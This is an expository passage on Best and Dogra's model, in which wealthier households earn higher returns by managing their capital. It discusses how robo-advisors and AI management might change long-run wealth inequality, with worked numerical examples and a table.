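Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which people choose how much effort to put into their investments. Households differ only in how much wealth they start with. Each divides its time between a job and managing its money, and its income is

income = p(e) × R × k + (1 − e) × w

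Here k is the household's wealth, e is the fraction of its time spent managing that wealth, and w is the full-time wage. A well-managed dollar returns R, including the dollar itself. The household gets a fraction p(e) of R, which rises with e and reaches 1 when the household manages its wealth full time.

A good investment plan works as well for the second million dollars as for the first. If full-time management adds 5 percentage points to the return, it brings in $50 million a year for someone with $1 billion and $500 for someone with $10,000. As in Arrow's model of information, the rich therefore put in more effort and earn more. Managing full time pays only for people whose wealth is at least

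w / (R × p′(1))

where p′(1) is how much the last bit of effort adds.

In the model, rich households save, and the extra capital pushes down returns until they are just high enough for full-time managers to choose to keep their wealth constant. Everybody is equally patient, so anyone who earns a lower return than these managers spends a little more than their income each year until they have no wealth left. The population eventually splits into a minority who own all the capital and a majority who live on wages.

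Suppose the wage is $50,000, capital per worker is $400,000, and each hour of management adds the same amount to the return. The table shows the model's long-run results under these assumptions.

| Extra return from managing full time | Least wealth an owner of capital can have | Largest possible share of people who own capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | Over $5 million | 7.4% |
| 0.5 points | Over $10 million | 3.8% |
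| 0.1 points | Over $50 million | 0.8% |

Suppose a woman has $8 million in an economy where the best-managed money earns 4 percent and unmanaged money earns 3. Managing her own money earns her an extra $80,000 a year, so she quits her $50,000 job to do it and preserves her fortune. Then a new robo-advisor raises the return on unmanaged money to 3.5 percent. Managing full time now adds only $40,000, so she goes back to work. But at 3.5 percent she no longer finds it worthwhile to preserve her whole fortune, and she starts to spend it. As people like her spend down their wealth, capital becomes scarcer and returns rise slightly, so the largest fortunes grow until they have replaced what the others spent.

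As the advantage of full-time management shrinks toward zero, the wealth of the poorest owner grows without limit. But if the advantage is exactly zero, everyone earns the same return without effort, and any distribution of wealth can last forever, including an unequal one, as in the original claim about AI advisors.

Best and Dogra note that fees on American stock funds fell from over 2 percent in 1980 to around 1 percent in 2007 while wealth inequality rose, as their model would predict. They don't claim that the lower fees caused the rise in inequality, and other rich countries had the same financial innovations without the same rise.

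### What the result depends on

The argument's main weakness, at least as a guide to policy, is that the process takes so long. Under the model's rules, with wages and returns at their long-run levels, the woman with $8 million would take about 420 years to run out of money if the robo-advisor paid 3.5 percent, and about 4,200 years if it paid 3.95 percent. A narrower gap makes the eventual inequality more extreme but also delays it. Taxes, wars and heirs who spend carelessly would disrupt the process long before then.

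The model also leaves out luck, so no business fails and nobody starts with nothing and builds a huge company. In Norway, though, about a quarter of the richest 0.1 percent had, on average, more debts than assets when they began working. Best and Dogra expect that if the model included uncertain wages, workers would keep some emergency savings, but that a much richer class of full-time managers could still exist.

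In the basic version, people also can't hand their money to someone who manages it better, as they can with real investment funds. Best and Dogra show that the result still holds when they add financial firms that take money from savers and lend it to full-time managers. As long as the firms have some costs, savers earn slightly less than managers do, and in the long run they still spend their wealth. Lowering the firms' costs has the same effect as the robo-advisor in the example.

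AI challenges a different assumption, that nobody can copy or sell a good investment plan. Best and Dogra defend it by pointing out that traders guard their strategies and buyers can't easily tell careful research from shoddy work. An AI advisor can give the same plan to millions of people at once. A strategy for beating the market would stop working if that many people used it, but a sensible mix of low-cost funds would not.

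### If an AI does the managing

In an appendix, Best and Dogra describe a version of the model in which households can keep working and hire a manager at the going wage instead of using their own time. The long-run results are much the same. An AI could be that manager, and its effect on inequality would depend on which kind of management it made cheaper.

If the best available management costs $50,000 a year and adds half a percentage point to returns, it pays for itself only on portfolios above $10 million. If an AI does the same job for $500, the threshold falls to $100,000, so many more people can earn the top return and have a reason to keep their wealth. If instead a free AI gets everyone most of the way to the top return, and the best management still costs $50,000 but adds only 0.1 points, the threshold rises to $50 million, as in the table. This second case looks more like a world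 in which everyone has a good chatbot and large funds buy more computing power and private data. But the remaining gap in returns is so small that it would take many centuries to affect the distribution of wealth.

If the AI is free and nobody can buy anything better, nothing in the model makes wealth more or less equal. Best and Dogra propose reducing inequality by having a few people manage capital for everyone and share most of the income, somewhat like the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned fund that pays residents a dividend. AI could make such a fund cheaper to run, but the fund would reduce inequality by giving everyone a claim on its income.

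### Why advice can still help poorer savers

This doesn't contradict the evidence that automated advice benefits people with modest savings now. Best and Dogra accept that narrower return gaps may reduce inequality in the short term. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that when Wealthfront lowered its account minimum, the middle-aged gained three times as much as millennials. That study and the one of Amundi's French robo-advisor each covered only a few years, too short a time for anyone's saving to noticeably change the return on capital across the economy.

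Advice could do more for poorer people by changing how much they save. Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that many, at all ages, had little financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year had more than $10,000 by age 30. The advice also gave more weight to future spending than economic models usually do, and it had retirees draw on their savings more slowly than those models recommend. If poorer people followed such advice and richer people already saved heavily, the two groups' saving rates would move closer together.

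The simulated savers, however, had wages. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, someone whose only income was a 5 percent return on $10,000 would have $500 a year to live on and could save little of it, even with good advice.
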